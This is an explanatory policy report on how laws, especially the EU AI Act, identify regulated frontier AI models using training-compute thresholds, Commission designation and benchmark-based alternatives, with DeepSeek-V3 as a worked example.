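# Identifying regulated frontier AI models without relying on training compute figures

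## How training compute came to define regulated models

Laws on advanced artificial intelligence put duties such as safety testing, incident reporting and protection against theft on only a small group of models, or on the companies that build them. Each law therefore needs a test, called its trigger, to decide which models or developers it covers. Since 2023 most legislators have chosen a trigger based on training compute, the total number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. The law applies when that total exceeds a fixed number. Legislators, regulators and researchers have also tried or proposed triggers based on benchmark scores, user numbers, training cost, company revenue, research spending and selection by officials. Most of these alternatives began as responses to a weakness in the compute figure or as additions to it.

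### Coverage and duties

*The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025), requested by Governor Gavin Newsom, describes the usual regulatory trigger as a simple decision rule under which anyone who exceeds a set value on some measure receives more scrutiny. Such thresholds are common in other fields. American labour law exempts businesses with less than $500,000 in annual gross revenue from certain record-keeping, and American banking law requires closer supervision of banks with assets of $250 billion or more.

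A law's trigger determines which companies it covers, and policymakers choose separately what those companies must do. President Biden's Executive Order 14110 of October 2023 required developers of models trained with more than 10^26 operations to notify the government, describe how they protected the model and share the results of adversarial safety tests. President Trump later revoked the order. The EU's AI Act, adopted in June 2024, presumes that a general-purpose AI model (one that can competently perform a wide range of distinct tasks) belongs in its stricter tier if its training used more than 10^25 operations. Providers in that tier must evaluate the model, reduce its risks, report serious incidents and keep it secure.

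How accurate a threshold needs to be depends on what it triggers. A crude threshold does little harm if crossing it only means notifying a regulator, but it does more if crossing it means months of testing. Risk also rises gradually, so any fixed threshold will cover some harmless models and miss some worrying ones.

### Counting the operations

A language model consists of a very large set of numbers called parameters. During training, computers run text through the model, measure how badly it predicts each next token (usually a word or part of a word), and adjust the parameters to improve its predictions. Each arithmetic step is a floating-point operation, or FLOP, and training compute is the total number of these steps. According to Heim and Koessler's *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024), one Nvidia A100, a chip widely used for AI, performs about 1.9 × 10^20 operations in a week at its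 rated speed. Reaching 10^25 operations in a week would take roughly 53,000 of these chips, and more in practice, because real training runs never keep them fully busy.

Anyone who knows two facts about a language model can estimate its training compute without watching the chips:

training compute ≈ 6 × active parameters × training tokens

The six is the approximate number of operations that training requires per active parameter for each token. Making a prediction takes about two, a multiplication and an addition, and working out how each parameter should change takes about four more.

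DeepSeek-V3, a model that the Chinese company DeepSeek released in December 2024, makes a convenient example because DeepSeek published the figures that most developers withhold. It has 671 billion parameters, but its design sends each token through only part of the network, so that 37 billion are active at a time. DeepSeek trained it on 14.8 trillion tokens:

6 × (37 × 10^9) × (14.8 × 10^12) ≈ 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP

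DeepSeek-V3's estimated training compute is a third of the EU's threshold of 10^25 floating-point operations. California's current law and New York's amended law both define a frontier model as a foundation model (a model trained on broad data and adaptable to many uses) above 10^26, about thirty times V3's figure. The estimate for V3 counts only its active parameters, the ones used to process each token. Counting all 671 billion parameters would give 6 × 10^25 and place the model well inside the EU's stricter tier. Although V3 falls below both thresholds, Bommasani and colleagues included R1, a reasoning model that DeepSeek built on top of V3, among their examples of the most capable models as of March 2025.

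There is less agreement about which operations to count than about how to calculate the total. Developers first train a model to predict text in a long stage called pretraining, then refine it in shorter stages, such as fine-tuning on selected examples. In *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance*, Pistillo and colleagues (2025) found no agreed standard for measuring training compute and noted that most estimates cover only the final pretraining run. The AI Act's recitals also count fine-tuning and the generation of synthetic training data. Heim and Koessler recommended leaving out the later stages because measuring compute again after every adjustment would take a lot of work for a small correction. They wrote that fine-tuning usually used about 1% as much compute as pretraining, and 14% in the largest case they knew of for a general-purpose model.

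### The case for compute

The argument for using compute starts from scaling laws, the regular relationship observed between training compute and a model's loss, meaning its error when it predicts text. More compute, used to train more parameters on more data, gives lower loss. Lower loss tends to bring more ability, and more able models can do more damage when they are misused or fail. Each of these relationships is weaker than the one before. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* gives the example of GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 model, whose smaller versions could barely add or multiply. Arithmetic ability appeared rather suddenly at around 2 × 10^22 operations.

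Heim and Koessler base their argument less on the strength of that link than on compute's practical advantages. Compute is a number that is easy to calculate. Developers budget for a training run in advance, so they know before it starts whether the model will cross a threshold, and a law can impose duties while the model is still being built. Companies that rent out chips can check how much compute is used without seeing the model's code or data. Cutting compute to stay under a threshold generally produces a weaker model, which is less of a concern. Because compute costs money, a high threshold spares universities and small firms.

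Heim and Koessler acknowledge that compute is a crude proxy for capability and a cruder one for risk. They want regulators to use it as an easy first filter for choosing which models to examine, and then to base the developer's obligations on evaluations of the model itself.

In September 2024, California Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047, a bill that would have covered models trained with more than 10^26 operations at a cost of more than $100 million. In his veto message, he questioned whether regulation should depend on cost and computation at all, rather than on a system's actual risks. *Abandon compute thresholds at your peril*, published in Transformer the following month, answered that somebody still has to decide which models to evaluate. Without a filter, every start-up with a new model would face expensive tests for dangerous abilities that the model almost certainly lacks. User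 numbers and demonstrated impact can be measured only after release, which is too late to prevent a first disaster. Those two measures and money spent also track performance less well than compute does.

That is a good argument against testing every model, but a weaker one against adding a second trigger alongside compute. Transformer suggested that a law could also cover models whose abilities match those of models above the compute threshold, though it called this "a bit of a fudge".

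### More capability for less training compute

Dean Ball made an economic objection in *Compute Thresholds are Ineffective*, a 2024 post in the newsletter Hyperdimensional. Banks want to grow, so a rule that applies to large banks fits their incentives, or at least doesn't directly oppose them. Compute, by contrast, is an expense that developers try to reduce with or without a law, and the techniques for reducing it spread. Ball saw two possible outcomes for a threshold, both bad. If the government keeps raising it to follow the leading developers, it regulates only a few large companies that already test their models, while smaller ones soon reach the same abilities unobserved. If the government leaves it unchanged, falling prices bring much of the industry above it.

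How much this matters depends on the size of the efficiency gains. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* cites research estimating that better algorithms improve language models as much as doubling training compute every nine months would. At that rate, a model that took 10^26 operations to train could be matched with 10^25 two and a half years later. Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, separated the sources of such gains by training small models on every combination of yearly model designs and public datasets from 2019 to 2025. Better data made training 12.0 times as efficient and better designs made it 3.7 times as efficient. Since the two effects were mostly independent, the combined gain is around 44-fold. The training runs used at most 10^19 operations and the models were scored on fairly easy questions, and Patel and Han suspect that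 careful data selection matters less for large models.

*>10x More Efficient Pretraining* describes a larger-scale result from Magic, a company that builds coding models. Magic matched the pretrained version of DeepSeek V4 Pro with about one-fiftieth of the operations. The run cost about half a million dollars and used around half as much compute as GPT-3, or about one-sixtieth of the EU's threshold.

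In distillation, a developer trains a large "teacher" model, then trains a smaller "student" on the teacher's outputs, so that the student gains similar abilities with far less compute. DistilBERT, an early example, kept 97% of its teacher's performance with 3% of the compute, according to a 2025 article by Epoch AI and policy writers from Google DeepMind. Compute thresholds usually count the student's training run but not the teacher's, which used most of the compute. In *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes*, Pistillo and Villalobos (2025) estimate that reusing models can reduce training compute by up to about a factor of ten, and they recommend that regulators allow for this when calculating a student's compute. With that adjustment, a student trained with 10^25 operations could count as a 10^26 model.

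Pistillo and Villalobos also describe a simpler way to stay under the threshold. A developer whose model is just below it could fine-tune that model on general data instead of training a larger one from scratch, which would exceed the threshold. Fine-tuning might give much of the same improvement, and the model would stay under the threshold if the law counts only the first run or counts the two runs separately. They propose that regulators add fine-tuning compute to the total once it exceeds 15% of the original training compute.

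Since late 2024 the bigger change has come from reinforcement learning. After pretraining, the model attempts problems and its successes are reinforced. Developers use this training to produce reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. Epoch AI compared OpenAI's GPT-4o with o1-high, a reasoning model probably built on it, and found that scores rose from 48% to 77% on a set of graduate-level science questions and from 50% to 95% on hard mathematics problems. The extra training likely used less than a tenth of GPT-4o's pretraining compute. If OpenAI had used the same amount of compute for more pretraining, performance would hardly have improved.

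DeepSeek's models show that a model can become much better at mathematics with little change in the compute figure used to regulate it. DeepSeek made R1-Zero by applying reinforcement learning to the pretrained V3, and its score on a competition mathematics exam rose from 10% to 71% after 8,000 training steps. Epoch AI estimates that this added a fifth to the pretraining compute. Counting all of it, as the EU's recitals suggest, raises the total from 3.3 × 10^24 to about 3.9 × 10^24 FLOP, still far below the 10^25 threshold.

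Heim and Koessler's advice to ignore the later stages is outdated for the same reason. By Epoch AI's estimate, the compute used for reasoning training was growing roughly tenfold every three to five months, while pretraining compute was growing four- to fivefold a year. That pace cannot last long, but if reasoning training started at a tenth of pretraining compute, it would overtake pretraining in well under a year. Counting reasoning compute solves only part of the problem, because an operation used for reasoning training may add much more capability than one used for pretraining, and a simple sum weights them equally.

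Finally, developers and users can improve a model's performance by using more compute when it runs. A model that generates longer reasoning, or produces many answers and picks the best, performs like a bigger one. Pistillo and Villalobos estimate that using 100 to 1,000 times the usual compute at this stage typically makes up for about 100 times less training compute. In mathematics and coding, still larger increases have made up for 1,000 to 10,000 times less. Giving the same model a code editor, a search engine and the means to run its own programs also lets it do things it could not do alone, without changing its training compute.

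### A sudden fall in pretraining loss

Heim and Koessler expected the link between compute and risk to weaken gradually, giving regulators time to adjust the numbers. Evidence from November 2026 makes that assumption look less likely to hold. In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki (2026), published the pretraining loss of the company's models since GPT-3.5 and proposed perplexity, a closely related measure, as a common yardstick for safety standards across companies. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) analysed the data for METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*. Across 13 models tested on a fixed sample of OpenAI's own code, loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 until early 2026 and has fallen by about 0.156 a year since, seven times as fast. Under ordinary scaling laws, the decline should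 slow if compute grows steadily.

How this affects a compute threshold depends on the cause. If OpenAI trained much larger models in 2026, a threshold would have caught them. If it found better methods, models below a fixed threshold can now be much stronger than they could a year ago. The chart plots loss against release date, so it doesn't show which explanation is right. A forum user, gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, favours a mixture of the two. On this account, OpenAI had failed to scale up its pretraining for two years, then solved the problem and applied two years of ordinary research and a backlog of unused computing power all at once. This is plausible, and if it is right, the steep trend might not last. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, raises the possibility that changes in how the models divide text into tokens have distorted the comparison,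 and notes that the test sample was small.

The flat part of the curve may matter more for the law. Mowshowitz points out that pretraining hardly improved in the almost three years between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, so nearly all of OpenAI's progress came from training done after pretraining. Lorica's *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (2026) cites GPT-4o and the reasoning model o3. The two had about the same pretraining loss, but GPT-4o had a capability score of 127 and o3 had 149. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) found strong evidence of a speed-up in three of four capability measures and traced it to reasoning models.

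A trigger based only on loss would therefore miss some gains in capability. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Anthropic's chief science officer, Kaplan (2026), responded to the proposal by publishing Anthropic's curve too, but warned that the measure leaves out reinforcement learning, the stage that teaches models to solve science problems and write code. In *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, Ivanov estimated the size of this gap using models whose parameters anyone can download. With pretraining quality held constant, capability still rose about half as fast as it did among the best of these models, with a likely range of 35% to 75%. It is uncertain whether the same holds inside the leading companies.

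### How many models cross the line

Some models will fall below a compute threshold, and many others will exceed it. In *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*, Kumar and Manning (2025) forecast how many will exceed it. They project the world's total AI computation, which they expect to grow about fourfold a year, and assign 30 to 40% of it to training released models. They then divide that share among large and small models in the proportions seen from 2017 to 2023.

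| Threshold | Models, December 2024 | Models, April 2025 | Forecast for end of 2028 (median) | 90% range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10^25 FLOP | about 20 | about 30 | 165 | 103–306 |
| 10^26 FLOP | none known | 2 | 81 | 45–148 |

The December figures come from Pistillo and Villalobos, and the rest come from Kumar and Manning. Both pairs of counts draw on Epoch AI's databases, which lag behind releases by some months. The median forecast is that more than five times as many models will be above the EU's threshold by the end of 2028 as in April 2025, and about forty times as many will be above 10^26.

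The number of regulated models could be lower than these counts, because some models will never reach the European or American market, and image and video generators may fall outside the definitions. It could also be higher, because companies that modify someone else's model could come under the rules. Even so, a regulator that planned its staff around 30 models would have far too few people. Kumar and Manning also tried a moving threshold, which covers any model trained with at least a tenth of the compute of the largest training run so far. In the median forecast, it captures a steady 14 to 16 models a year. That solves the workload problem but not Ball's complaint, because a model falls below the threshold as training runs grow, even though its abilities stay the same.

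### Other kinds of trigger

Bommasani and colleagues sort the possible triggers into four groups, and give a counterpart for each from another area of law.

| Group | Example for AI | Counterpart elsewhere |
|---|---|---|
| Developer | Number of employees | Firms with ten or fewer workers keep fewer injury records |
| Cost | Compute used to train the model | Plants that emit 100 or 250 tons of a pollutant a year need a permit |
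| Model | Score on a test of finding software flaws | Children's products may contain at most 100 parts per million of lead |
| Impact | Number of commercial users | Online platforms with 45 million monthly EU users face extra rules |

They advise against general measures of company size, because a small firm can build a very influential model (DeepSeek is their example) and a giant in another industry may only be experimenting with AI. They also would not use compute alone. In their view, tests of risk and measures of impact are closer to what safety laws are meant to address, but the methods for both are immature.

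One useful question when comparing triggers across these groups is whether each one tracks risk. Bommasani and colleagues recommend choosing a trigger to suit the law's purpose, so a rule against misuse would be triggered by a model's dangerous abilities, and a rule about society's dependence on AI by how much the model is used.

A developer can estimate training compute before training starts, but it has benchmark scores only once the model exists and user numbers only after release. A law can hardly require a company to choose its training data carefully if the company learns a year later that the law covers it.

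Outsiders can verify a benchmark result by rerunning the benchmark, but they may have no way to see the size of a training dataset. Bommasani and colleagues warn that few companies may comply with a rule if they decide for themselves whether it applies to them, citing an earlier New York rule on AI that left this decision to companies.

A developer can avoid a compute threshold by training with less compute, and it is hard to tell whether the aim was to escape the law or to save money. SB 1047 tried to close one route around its threshold by also covering models that a developer made by fine-tuning a covered model with at least 3 × 10^25 operations, at a cost above $10 million. But its provisions on derivatives dealt with copies of a covered model, so a new, smaller model trained on a covered model's outputs could have stayed outside the bill's scope.

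## European Union: designating a model by decision

Any fixed compute threshold misses a model whose developer reached the same abilities with less training compute. The EU's AI Act can still cover such a model, because it lets the European Commission, the EU's executive, place a general-purpose AI model in the stricter tier even if its training used less than 10^25 FLOP. This decision is called designation, and the Commission's AI Office, which supervises general-purpose AI models, does the underlying work. The Commission has been able to designate models since 2 August 2025. As of early December 2026, it does not appear to have announced a designation.

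### How a model enters the stricter tier

The stricter tier is for models "with systemic risk". In the Act's definition, such a risk comes from the capabilities of the most advanced models and has a significant effect on the EU market, either because the model is so widely used or because it could do large-scale harm to health, safety, fundamental rights or society. The European Commission's *Article 51* page, which carries the law as it stood on 27 July 2026, gives two conditions. A model needs to meet only one of them:

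- It has high-impact capabilities, evaluated with suitable technical tools such as benchmarks (fixed sets of tasks on which models are scored).
- The Commission has decided that its capabilities or impact are equivalent to those of such a model.

High-impact capabilities are those that match or exceed the capabilities recorded in the most advanced general-purpose models. The standard is relative, so it rises whenever somebody releases a more capable model.

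Under the first condition, the law presumes that a model above the 10^25 threshold has high-impact capabilities unless the provider, the company that puts the model on the EU market, shows otherwise. The European Commission's *Recital 111* page, which reproduces a passage from the Act's preamble, describes compute as one of several approximations for capability. The recital also says the Commission should adjust the threshold over time and add benchmarks to it. The Commission can make both changes through a delegated act, a kind of secondary legislation that doesn't require a new law.

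Under the procedure in Article 52, a provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of its model meeting the first condition, or of learning that it will (European Commission, *Article 52*). Companies book chips long before a training run starts, so the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) tell providers to estimate total training compute in advance. The two-week notification period can therefore end before the model exists. The estimate should be accurate to within 30%, and a provider whose first estimate is below the threshold must keep counting compute throughout the model's development.

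The Commission can designate a model in two situations. The first is when the provider should have notified the Commission about the model but did not. The duties then apply from the day the model met the condition for notification, and the provider may have to pay a fine. The second is when the Commission concludes, after considering the criteria in Annex XIII of the Act, that a model is equivalent to the most advanced ones. The duties then start when the Commission informs the provider.

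A provider can ask the Commission to reassess an Annex XIII designation, but only after six months and only for reasons that have arisen since the decision. The Commission may decline. If it reassesses the model and keeps the designation, the provider has to wait another six months before asking again. A provider that thinks the original decision was wrong when it was made would presumably have to go to the EU courts. The most obvious new reason is that better models have come out, since a model that matched the best may be well behind them six months later.

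Article 52 also requires the Commission to publish a list of all models in the stricter tier and keep it up to date, while protecting trade secrets.

### Alerts from the scientific panel

The European Commission can start a designation on its own initiative or after a "qualified alert", a formal warning from a panel of independent scientists. According to the Commission's *Article 90* page, the panel may issue an alert if it has reason to suspect that a model poses a concrete, identifiable risk at EU level or meets one of the conditions in Article 51. The alert must name a contact at the provider and set out the facts and the panel's reasons. Under the implementing rules in Springlex's *Article 18 Procedure to issue qualified alerts* (2025), a simple majority of the panel's members must agree, currently 31 of 60.

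The panel needs only reasoned suspicion to issue an alert, a lower bar than the Commission must meet to designate a model. This makes sense because the panel may be working from public test results and an alert only opens an inquiry. The Commission may then do nothing, or it may demand information or evaluate the model itself after informing the board of national representatives that oversees the Act.

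Article 52 mentions designation only after alerts on the first ground, a concrete risk, although the second ground is closer to the question of classification. This drafting gap should matter little in practice, because the Commission can still designate a model on its own initiative after a panel alert on the second ground.

For most of the period since August 2025, when the Commission gained the power to designate models, there was no panel to send an alert. ERA Portal Austria's *Commission sets up expert bodies to strengthen AI Act enforcement* (2026) reported the panel's appointments in June 2026. On 9 October the panel held a special meeting about self-improving AI, the difficulty of monitoring models, and incidents in which people lost control of them. The European Commission's page on the panel, last updated on 5 November, describes that meeting but mentions no qualified alert.

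### The seven criteria in Annex XIII

*Annex XIII*, as reproduced by the compliance firm Prighter, lists the criteria the Commission must take into account. The table groups them by who has the relevant information and applies them to DeepSeek-V3.

| Criterion | Who has the facts | DeepSeek-V3 |
|---|---|---|
| (a) Number of parameters | The developer | 671 billion, of which 37 billion are active at a time |
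| (b) Quality or size of the training data | The developer | 14.8 trillion tokens; quality is hard to judge from outside |
| (c) Training compute, or signs of it such as cost, time and energy | The developer, and partly its suppliers of chips and power | About 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP |
| (d) Types of input and output, including special ones such as biological sequences | Anyone who can use the model | Text in, text out |
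| (e) Benchmarks and other capability tests, including adaptability, autonomy and access to tools | Anyone who can test the model | Anyone can download the model and test it |
| (f) Reach in the EU market, presumed at 10,000 registered business users | The developer and other companies that host the model | DeepSeek can count only its own customers |
| (g) Number of registered end users | The developer and other companies that host the model | DeepSeek can count only its own customers |

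The annex neither weights the criteria nor sets a pass mark, and Recital 111 calls for an "overall assessment". The Commission can therefore respond to a kind of model that nobody foresaw in 2024. But a provider below the threshold can't work out in advance whether the Commission will designate its model.

Most developers withhold the first three facts. Even when they are known, as they are for V3, they describe how the model was built and are only weak evidence of what it can do. Outsiders can test capability without the developer's help, either by downloading the model or by paying for access. But a hosted model may refuse dangerous tasks that it is able to do, and outside testers may lack the tools to bring out its full ability. Because these tests can understate what a model can do, a high score is better evidence than a low one.

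The European Commission's explanations of the designation criteria emphasise factors that outsiders can observe. In an earlier set of questions and answers, it gave capability evaluations, user numbers, scalability and access to tools as examples, but not parameters, data or compute. In a later answer about AI agents (systems that take actions as well as produce text), it wrote that a model's autonomy or use of tools "can be decisive". Neither document explains how to combine scores from different tests into one judgement.

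Criterion (c) gives investigators a way around a missing compute figure, because cost, training time and energy use can stand in for it. The Commission's guidelines include a formula that shows how:

training compute = number of chips × seconds of use × peak speed × share of peak speed achieved

One of the guidelines' examples is an image generator trained for 200,000 chip hours on Nvidia A100s. Each chip has a peak speed of about 300 trillion operations a second, and the Commission assumes that the run achieved half of that:

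200,000 × 3,600 × (3 × 10^14) × 0.5 ≈ 1.1 × 10^23 FLOP

An investigator who doesn't know the chip hours can estimate them by dividing the electricity used by the power each chip draws, or the rental bill by the hourly price per chip. In the example, a $400,000 bill at $2 an hour would imply 200,000 chip hours. Each step adds an assumption about prices, hardware or efficiency. An estimate that could be wrong by a factor of two is good enough for a model ten times above or below the threshold, but not for one close to it.

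### Arguing a model out of the tier

A provider whose model was trained with more than 10^25 FLOP can try to rebut the presumption. It has to send its arguments with its notification and has the burden of proof. The usual argument would be that the model does not match the most advanced ones. The Commission expects benchmark results, or forecasts of them if training is unfinished, and strongly advises providers to add details such as the model's design, size, data and expected use of tools. It will accept the argument only if the evidence "manifestly" calls the presumption into question. This will be harder to show for a model far above the threshold than for one just over it.

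The provider's duties continue while the Commission considers its argument. If the Commission intends to reject the argument, the provider receives a draft decision and can respond. If the Commission accepts it, the duties end when the provider hears the result. The provider has to notify the Commission again if the facts change substantially, and the Commission can still designate the model later under Annex XIII.

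Article 52 also allows a provider to argue that its model, despite having high-impact capabilities, poses no systemic risk because of its specific characteristics. The Commission does not accept safety measures as grounds for this, so a provider can't avoid the tier by showing, for example, that its model refuses to help with cyberattacks. In the Commission's view, a model with such safeguards still poses the risk, and the provider has to keep assessing and reducing it. Exempting a model because of its safeguards would end the provider's duty under the tier to maintain them. The provider can still use the same measures to show that it is meeting the tier's duties.

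The Act treats successful rebuttals as exceptional, but they may not stay rare if the threshold remains at 10^25 FLOP. Kumar and Manning's median forecast is that 165 models will exceed it by the end of 2028, and most of them can't be among the most advanced in the world. Many providers could then truthfully argue that their models are less advanced, and the AI Office would have to examine each claim.

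The Commission compares a model with the most advanced ones at the time of notification. A model near the frontier on that date may be far behind it two years later, but the right to reassessment covers only models designated under Annex XIII. Article 52 gives no matching right to a provider whose model entered the tier through its compute, so that provider may have no way to get an aging model removed from the tier.

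### A capable model below the threshold

It is unclear whether a company has to notify the Commission if it trains a model with 5 × 10^24 FLOP and finds that the model equals the best in the world.

On the plain wording of the AI Act, a model can belong to the systemic-risk tier without crossing the compute threshold or being designated by the Commission. Article 51 puts a model in the tier if it has high-impact capabilities, and the compute figure is only one way of presuming them. Article 52 requires any provider whose model meets that condition to notify the Commission, and does not mention compute. Recital 113, reproduced in Mishcon de Reya's *Recital 113*, also lets the Commission designate a model that was not previously known to meet the requirements. This power would make little sense if a model could meet them only by crossing a published threshold or by the Commission's own decision.

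The duty to notify is narrower under the Commission's guidelines. A footnote limits it to two cases: a model that crosses 10^25, and a substantial modification of a model that already has high-impact capabilities. This holds until the Commission adopts a delegated act that changes the threshold or adds benchmarks. The company in the example therefore need not notify anyone and can wait to see whether the Commission designates its model. *Letter to Virkkunen about AI code* (2025), sent to the EU's technology chief Henna Virkkunen, describes the system in much the same way, with a presumption based on compute above the threshold and designation below it.

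A practical argument for the narrow view is that a company cannot apply the test "match or exceed the most advanced models" to itself until somebody decides which benchmarks count and how close a score has to be. A two-week deadline, with fines for missing it, needs a clear starting point, and crossing the 10^25 threshold provides one.

But the guidelines aren't entirely consistent, because they also state that a model is in the tier, and its provider has to comply, from the moment it meets either condition in Article 51. If so, the company in the example might already have to test and secure its model, though it would not have to report that the model exists. In a more recent answer about enforcement, the European Commission wrote that providers must notify it when they know they are developing "one of the most advanced models", which again sounds like a test of capability.

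The choice between these views affects when the duties start and whether the company can be punished for not reporting its model. The guidelines do not bind providers, and only the EU's Court of Justice can settle what the Act means. But the guidelines set out how the Commission intends to enforce the Act, so a company below the threshold runs little risk in relying on them. For now, 10^25 is the boundary for self-reporting, and the Commission has to find any capable model below it.

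### Which versions count as the same model

Developers update their models often, so a decision designating a model has to specify which versions count as the same model. The Commission defines this broadly, treating everything the same provider builds on one large pretraining run as the same model, both before and after release. DeepSeek's V3 and R1 therefore appear to be one model, and a designation would cover both.

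Providers generally have to count all compute that contributes to a model's capabilities, including compute used for reasoning training and for generating private synthetic data. If a provider generates 100 samples and trains on the best ten, it has to count the compute used to generate all 100. Providers can leave out compute used for safety tests, failed experiments and training separate models that score the main model's answers.

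A developer that uses distillation can also leave out the compute used to train the teacher model, although Pistillo and Villalobos recommended including it. The developer must count the compute used to run the teacher to produce private training data, but this is usually small compared with the compute used to create the teacher. A distilled model can therefore be strong even if its counted compute is far below 10^25 FLOP, which makes it an obvious candidate for designation.

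A company that modifies another company's model becomes the provider of a new model only if the change is significant. As a rough guide, the Commission considers whether the modification used more than a third of the original training compute, which for V3 is about 1.1 × 10^24 FLOP. If the company can't find out or estimate the original figure, it uses a third of 10^25 FLOP for a model in the stricter tier. For other models it uses a third of 10^23 FLOP, the level above which the Commission generally treats a model as general-purpose.

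The one-third mark can miss important modifications. DeepSeek's reasoning training greatly improved V3's mathematics but, by Epoch AI's estimate, used only about a fifth of V3's pretraining compute. Another company that did the same training on a downloaded copy of V3 would have stayed below the mark, and the Commission would not normally have treated it as a provider. The mark is only indicative, so the Commission could still decide that the change was significant. When it wrote the guidelines, the Commission expected few modifications to reach the mark and presented the rule as one for the future.

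If the Commission designated V3 and another company then modified it beyond the one-third mark, the Commission would presume that the new version also had high-impact capabilities. That company would have to notify the Commission and take on the duties of the stricter tier.

### What the Commission has done so far

The Commission does not appear to have published the list that Article 52 requires, or announced any designation. Models above 10^25 FLOP, however, enter the systemic-risk tier without a designation, and the AI Office has been holding technical discussions with their providers since 2025. Mätzler reports in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that providers of models with systemic risk received extra questions in the first formal requests, sent in August 2026. The AI Office must therefore have an internal record of which models are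 in the tier.

That record seems to rest mainly on what providers report. Uuk (2026), in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*, describes an open letter to EU leaders from two members of the European Parliament and several civil society groups and researchers. The signatories complain that the Act's most demanding duties depend on providers' own declarations, and they ask the EU to build the capacity to check claims about compute and test results. A published list would help with this with little effort, because researchers and competitors could point out models missing from it.

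The threshold was still 10^25 in the consolidated law of 27 July 2026, which includes the changes made by the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI. The regulation did not change the wording of Articles 51 and 52, and it affects this part of the system indirectly. Its preamble calls for more permanent expert staff at the AI Office and simpler fees for national governments that consult the scientific panel. The regulation also gives the AI Office wider authority over AI products built on general-purpose models when the same corporate group makes both.

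LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026) summarises an internal Commission note from February 2026 that the news service MLex had seen. The note listed a review of the threshold among the year's priorities and work on the criteria for systemic risk among the items to set aside. It was unclear whether the Commission might still adopt those items in 2026.

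This order of work leaves the harder problem for later. Thomas Regnier, a Commission spokesperson, told Pinsent Masons, a law firm that publishes legal news, that large numbers of models were probably above the threshold, while DeepSeek had shown that "frontier capabilities can also be reached with less compute". No single threshold solves both problems. A higher one would release ordinary models but miss more of the efficient ones, while a lower one would catch the efficient models along with many that pose little risk. Raising the threshold would make sense if the Commission also had a reliable way to find strong models below it, and clearer criteria for designation would be a large part of that. The Commission can draw on six reports (European Commission, 2025) from a pool of experts on classifying models, which its research service, the Joint Research Centre, coordinated between September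 2024 and June 2025.

### The case for designating DeepSeek-V3

Designation is meant for models like DeepSeek-V3. *DeepSeek*, an analysis by the American think tank CSIS, describes the question of whether the stricter rules would apply to R1 as a likely early test of how the AI Office interprets the Act.

The compute presumption, which applies above 10^25 FLOP, does not cover DeepSeek-V3. Training V3, including its reasoning training, took about 3.9 × 10^24 FLOP. Even if that estimate were 30% too low, the total would be about 5.6 × 10^24. Multiplying by all 671 billion parameters would put V3 over the threshold, but the Commission offers that formula only for some dense models, which use all their parameters for every token, and V3 does not. DeepSeek could use another 6 × 10^24 FLOP on models built from the same pretraining run before it had to notify the Commission.

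The Commission would therefore have to show that V3's capabilities or impact are equivalent to those of the most advanced models. It would need tests of what the model can do, because the published parameters, data and compute would not be enough. They show that V3 is large, but its compute is a third of the amount at which the Act presumes high-impact capabilities.

Good evidence would come from testing V3 and R1 against the leading models of the same date, with the same tools and the same amount of time to reason, since both can change the result. The tests would need to cover a broad set of tasks, because R1's gains in mathematics could coexist with weaknesses elsewhere. Some tasks should measure abilities connected with systemic risk, such as finding flaws in software. Independent teams could repeat the work on their own computers. If R1 matched the leaders on most of these tests, the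 Commission would have a strong argument for designation. Bommasani and colleagues included R1 among the most capable models of March 2025, which is a good reason to run such tests but not a substitute for them.

Other worries about DeepSeek would matter less to a designation decision. MLex's *China’s DeepSeek faces EU AI Office regulatory scrutiny across range of risks* cites an internal document showing that the AI Office was watching the company closely over government surveillance, military uses and misuse by malicious actors. The Annex XIII criteria do not include the developer's nationality or its relations with its government. Misuse is relevant only to the extent that the model's capabilities or reach would make it more serious.

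The date of the decision may matter most. The Commission would compare V3 with the most advanced models, and the case for designating it on capability was strongest in early 2025, some months before the Commission had the power to designate any model. Developers have since released much stronger models, including DeepSeek's own V4 Pro. To designate V3 in December 2026, the Commission would have to rely on the model's impact and show that very many businesses or people in the EU still use it.

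A late designation would also achieve less. DeepSeek would lose any exemptions it now has as an open-source provider, and would have to document the model for regulators and for companies that build on it. It would also have to assess and reduce the model's risks, but it could not recall copies already downloaded. The Act gives providers until 2 August 2027 to bring models that were on the EU market before August 2025 into compliance, and the Commission applies that date to a model's whole life. If V3 was available in the EU from its release in December 2024, DeepSeek would apparently have more than two and a half years from then to comply in full.

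## A proposed European test based on benchmark scores

To compare DeepSeek-V3 with the most advanced models, the Commission would need a way to combine scores from different tests. *A Proposal to Identify High-Impact Capabilities in General-Purpose AI Models* (Hobbhahn, Hovy and Vanschoren, 2025) sets out a method that combines a model's benchmark scores into a single number and compares it with the number for a reference model. The regulator chooses the reference model, and any model that scores at least as high would count as having high-impact capabilities, the Act's standard for its stricter tier.

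The study is one of six that outside experts wrote for the Joint Research Centre. It does not represent the Commission's position, and its authors leave open whether the method would satisfy the Act. The July 2026 consolidated version of the Act still contains no benchmarks alongside the compute threshold.

### Choosing the benchmarks

The study recommends that an expert group help the regulator choose benchmarks. A benchmark should be widely accepted (more than 100 citations would be one simple sign) and should test general ability or add a skill that the other benchmarks miss. Its questions should be public so providers can run it themselves. One skilled person should be able to set it up and run it within three days, for less than about $1,000. The best models must also have room to improve on it. The study considers a benchmark saturated when the three most capable models score within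 one percentage point of the maximum.

| Benchmark | Task | Room for improvement, according to the study |
|---|---|---|
| MMLU-Pro | Exam questions with ten possible answers | Possibly almost none |
| GPQA-diamond | Science questions that can take an expert over 30 minutes | Clearly some in February 2025 |
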